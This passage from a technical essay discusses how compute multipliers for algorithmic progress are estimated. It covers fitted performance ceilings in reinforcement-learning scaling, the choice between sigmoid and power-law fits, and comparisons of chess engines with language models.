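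Improvements that only speed up training always have a finite compute multiplier, but those that raise the performance ceiling may not. In one test, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. If the older version's fitted ceiling is right, no amount of compute would take it to 0.55. Most other changes, such as how the training averages its errors, mainly affected speed.

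The two kinds of improvement can also conflict. Allowing up to 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 slowed early learning but led to a higher ceiling. The longer limit's multiplier is below 1 at small compute budgets, passes 1 where the curves cross, and becomes infinite at the pass rate where the shorter limit levels off. Someone who tested both limits only at a small budget would have chosen the shorter one, despite its lower ceiling.

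Three repeated runs gave ceilings that varied by up to 0.015 in either direction, so the paper uses 0.02 as its margin of error. To see what this does to a multiplier, take an invented method that starts at a pass rate of 0.20, with $B$ at 1.7 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ at 5,000 GPU-hours:

| Pass rate to match | GPU-hours if the ceiling is 0.58 | GPU-hours if it is 0.60 | GPU-hours if it is 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
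| 0.50 | 10,900 | 9,500 | 8,600 |
| 0.55 | 21,200 | 15,700 | 12,900 |
| 0.58 | Never | 28,300 | 18,800 |

The error changes the required compute by only 10% to 15% at pass rates well below the ceiling, but at 0.58 it determines whether the method can reach that pass rate at all.

The choice of curve can matter more than the margin of error. For a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, a sigmoid fitted to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 hours gave a ceiling of 0.645, close to the level of about 0.65 at which the run levelled off. A power law fitted to the same results gave a ceiling of 1.0. Leaving out results below 5,000 hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74 but didn't change the sigmoid's.

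This is good evidence for the sigmoid, but the prediction covered only a doubling of compute. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), most training runs stop long before the plateau, and several groups instead fit a straight line to pass rate against the logarithm of compute. The paper finds that both curves fit very well and reliably predict math results up to twice the compute, but are less successful in coding and planning. They imply very different multipliers, however, because the straight line has no ceiling and gives a finite answer even for impossible pass rates above 100%.

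*EdgeBench* (2026), which studies how AI systems improve with time spent in an environment, also finds that several S-shaped curves fit almost equally well. It chooses the sigmoid because that curve implies a process in which progress is fastest when a system has many skills to build on and many problems left to solve. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't measure the ceiling.

A stable fit doesn't show that the fitted ceiling is correct either. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits a sigmoid to the share of its training problems that a model has solved at least once. Removing up to 30% of the final data, or a random half of all the data, moved the fitted ceiling by only 1.1%. The paper still treats its ceilings as a supplement to long training runs, because nobody can observe the true ones.

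These curves also follow a single network through training, which can inflate a multiplier, as it can for game-playing agents. In experiments by Khatri et al., a larger model overtook a smaller one with a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement-learning compute. That fraction excludes the compute used to train each model before reinforcement learning.

### Differences that no rescaling removes

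The Stockfish multiplier of 32, or about 1.5 a year, measures savings in search compute, while the estimates from language-model loss measure savings in training compute. So even if the conversion from scores to compute were perfect, a yearly factor of 2.7 for language models wouldn't show that their algorithms improved faster than chess software. Stockfish's gain is more like a reduction in the compute a language model uses when it runs to produce an answer of the same quality.

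The distinction matters more for recent language models because they also "think" for longer before answering. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the switch to these reasoning models was equivalent to about a 10-fold increase in training compute, but required much more compute per answer. A multiplier that counts only training compute would include the improvement but omit the extra compute used to answer.

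Ho and colleagues find their halving time for compute consistent with Dorner's doubling times for sample efficiency in games. But sample efficiency on Atari is measured in frames, and the amount of training text is a closer counterpart to frames than compute is. Using the rounded constants from their fit with an irreducible loss, we calculate that the effective amount of data doubled about every 10 months, near the lower end of Dorner's range of 10 to 18 months. This agreement is weak evidence, because the uncertainty in that fit is large enough to include no improvement in the use of data.

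Text is also a less consistent unit than frames, because developers can choose better text, while every agent that plays *Breakout* gets its frames from the same game. Ho and colleagues can't separate the effects of better data from those of better use of the data, so their multiplier includes both. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a claimed 10-fold gain in efficiency from one newer dataset, although most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another.

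Loss has an advantage over Elo because a model's loss on a fixed text doesn't depend on other models, while an engine's rating can change when new opponents join the pool. But loss values from different texts or tokenizers aren't comparable, and Ho and colleagues warn that researchers may have moved to more favourable ways of testing over the years.

The capability scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* are relative, like Elo. The predicted scores stay the same if a constant is added to every capability and difficulty, or if the scale is stretched and the benchmark slopes adjust to match. The multiplier doesn't change either, because stretching the scale changes the yearly gain and the gain per doubling by the same factor. The choice of benchmarks does affect the multiplier. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, just as adding copies of one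 engine can affect a rating pool.

The level of performance is the hardest difference to remove. We could compare the multiplier for Stockfish at a rating of 3500 with the multiplier for a Transformer at a loss of 2.5, but we have no rule for deciding whether these levels are equivalent. The choice of level can matter more than all the other differences, since the estimated total multiplier for language models is 20 at $10^{16}$ FLOP and 3,360 at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.

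Games and language models trained with equal compute can still be at different distances from their best possible performance. About $10^{16}$ FLOP is enough for perfect play in 9×9 Hex, after which further training can't improve the results. A language model trained with the same compute is tiny by current standards and still far from its irreducible loss.
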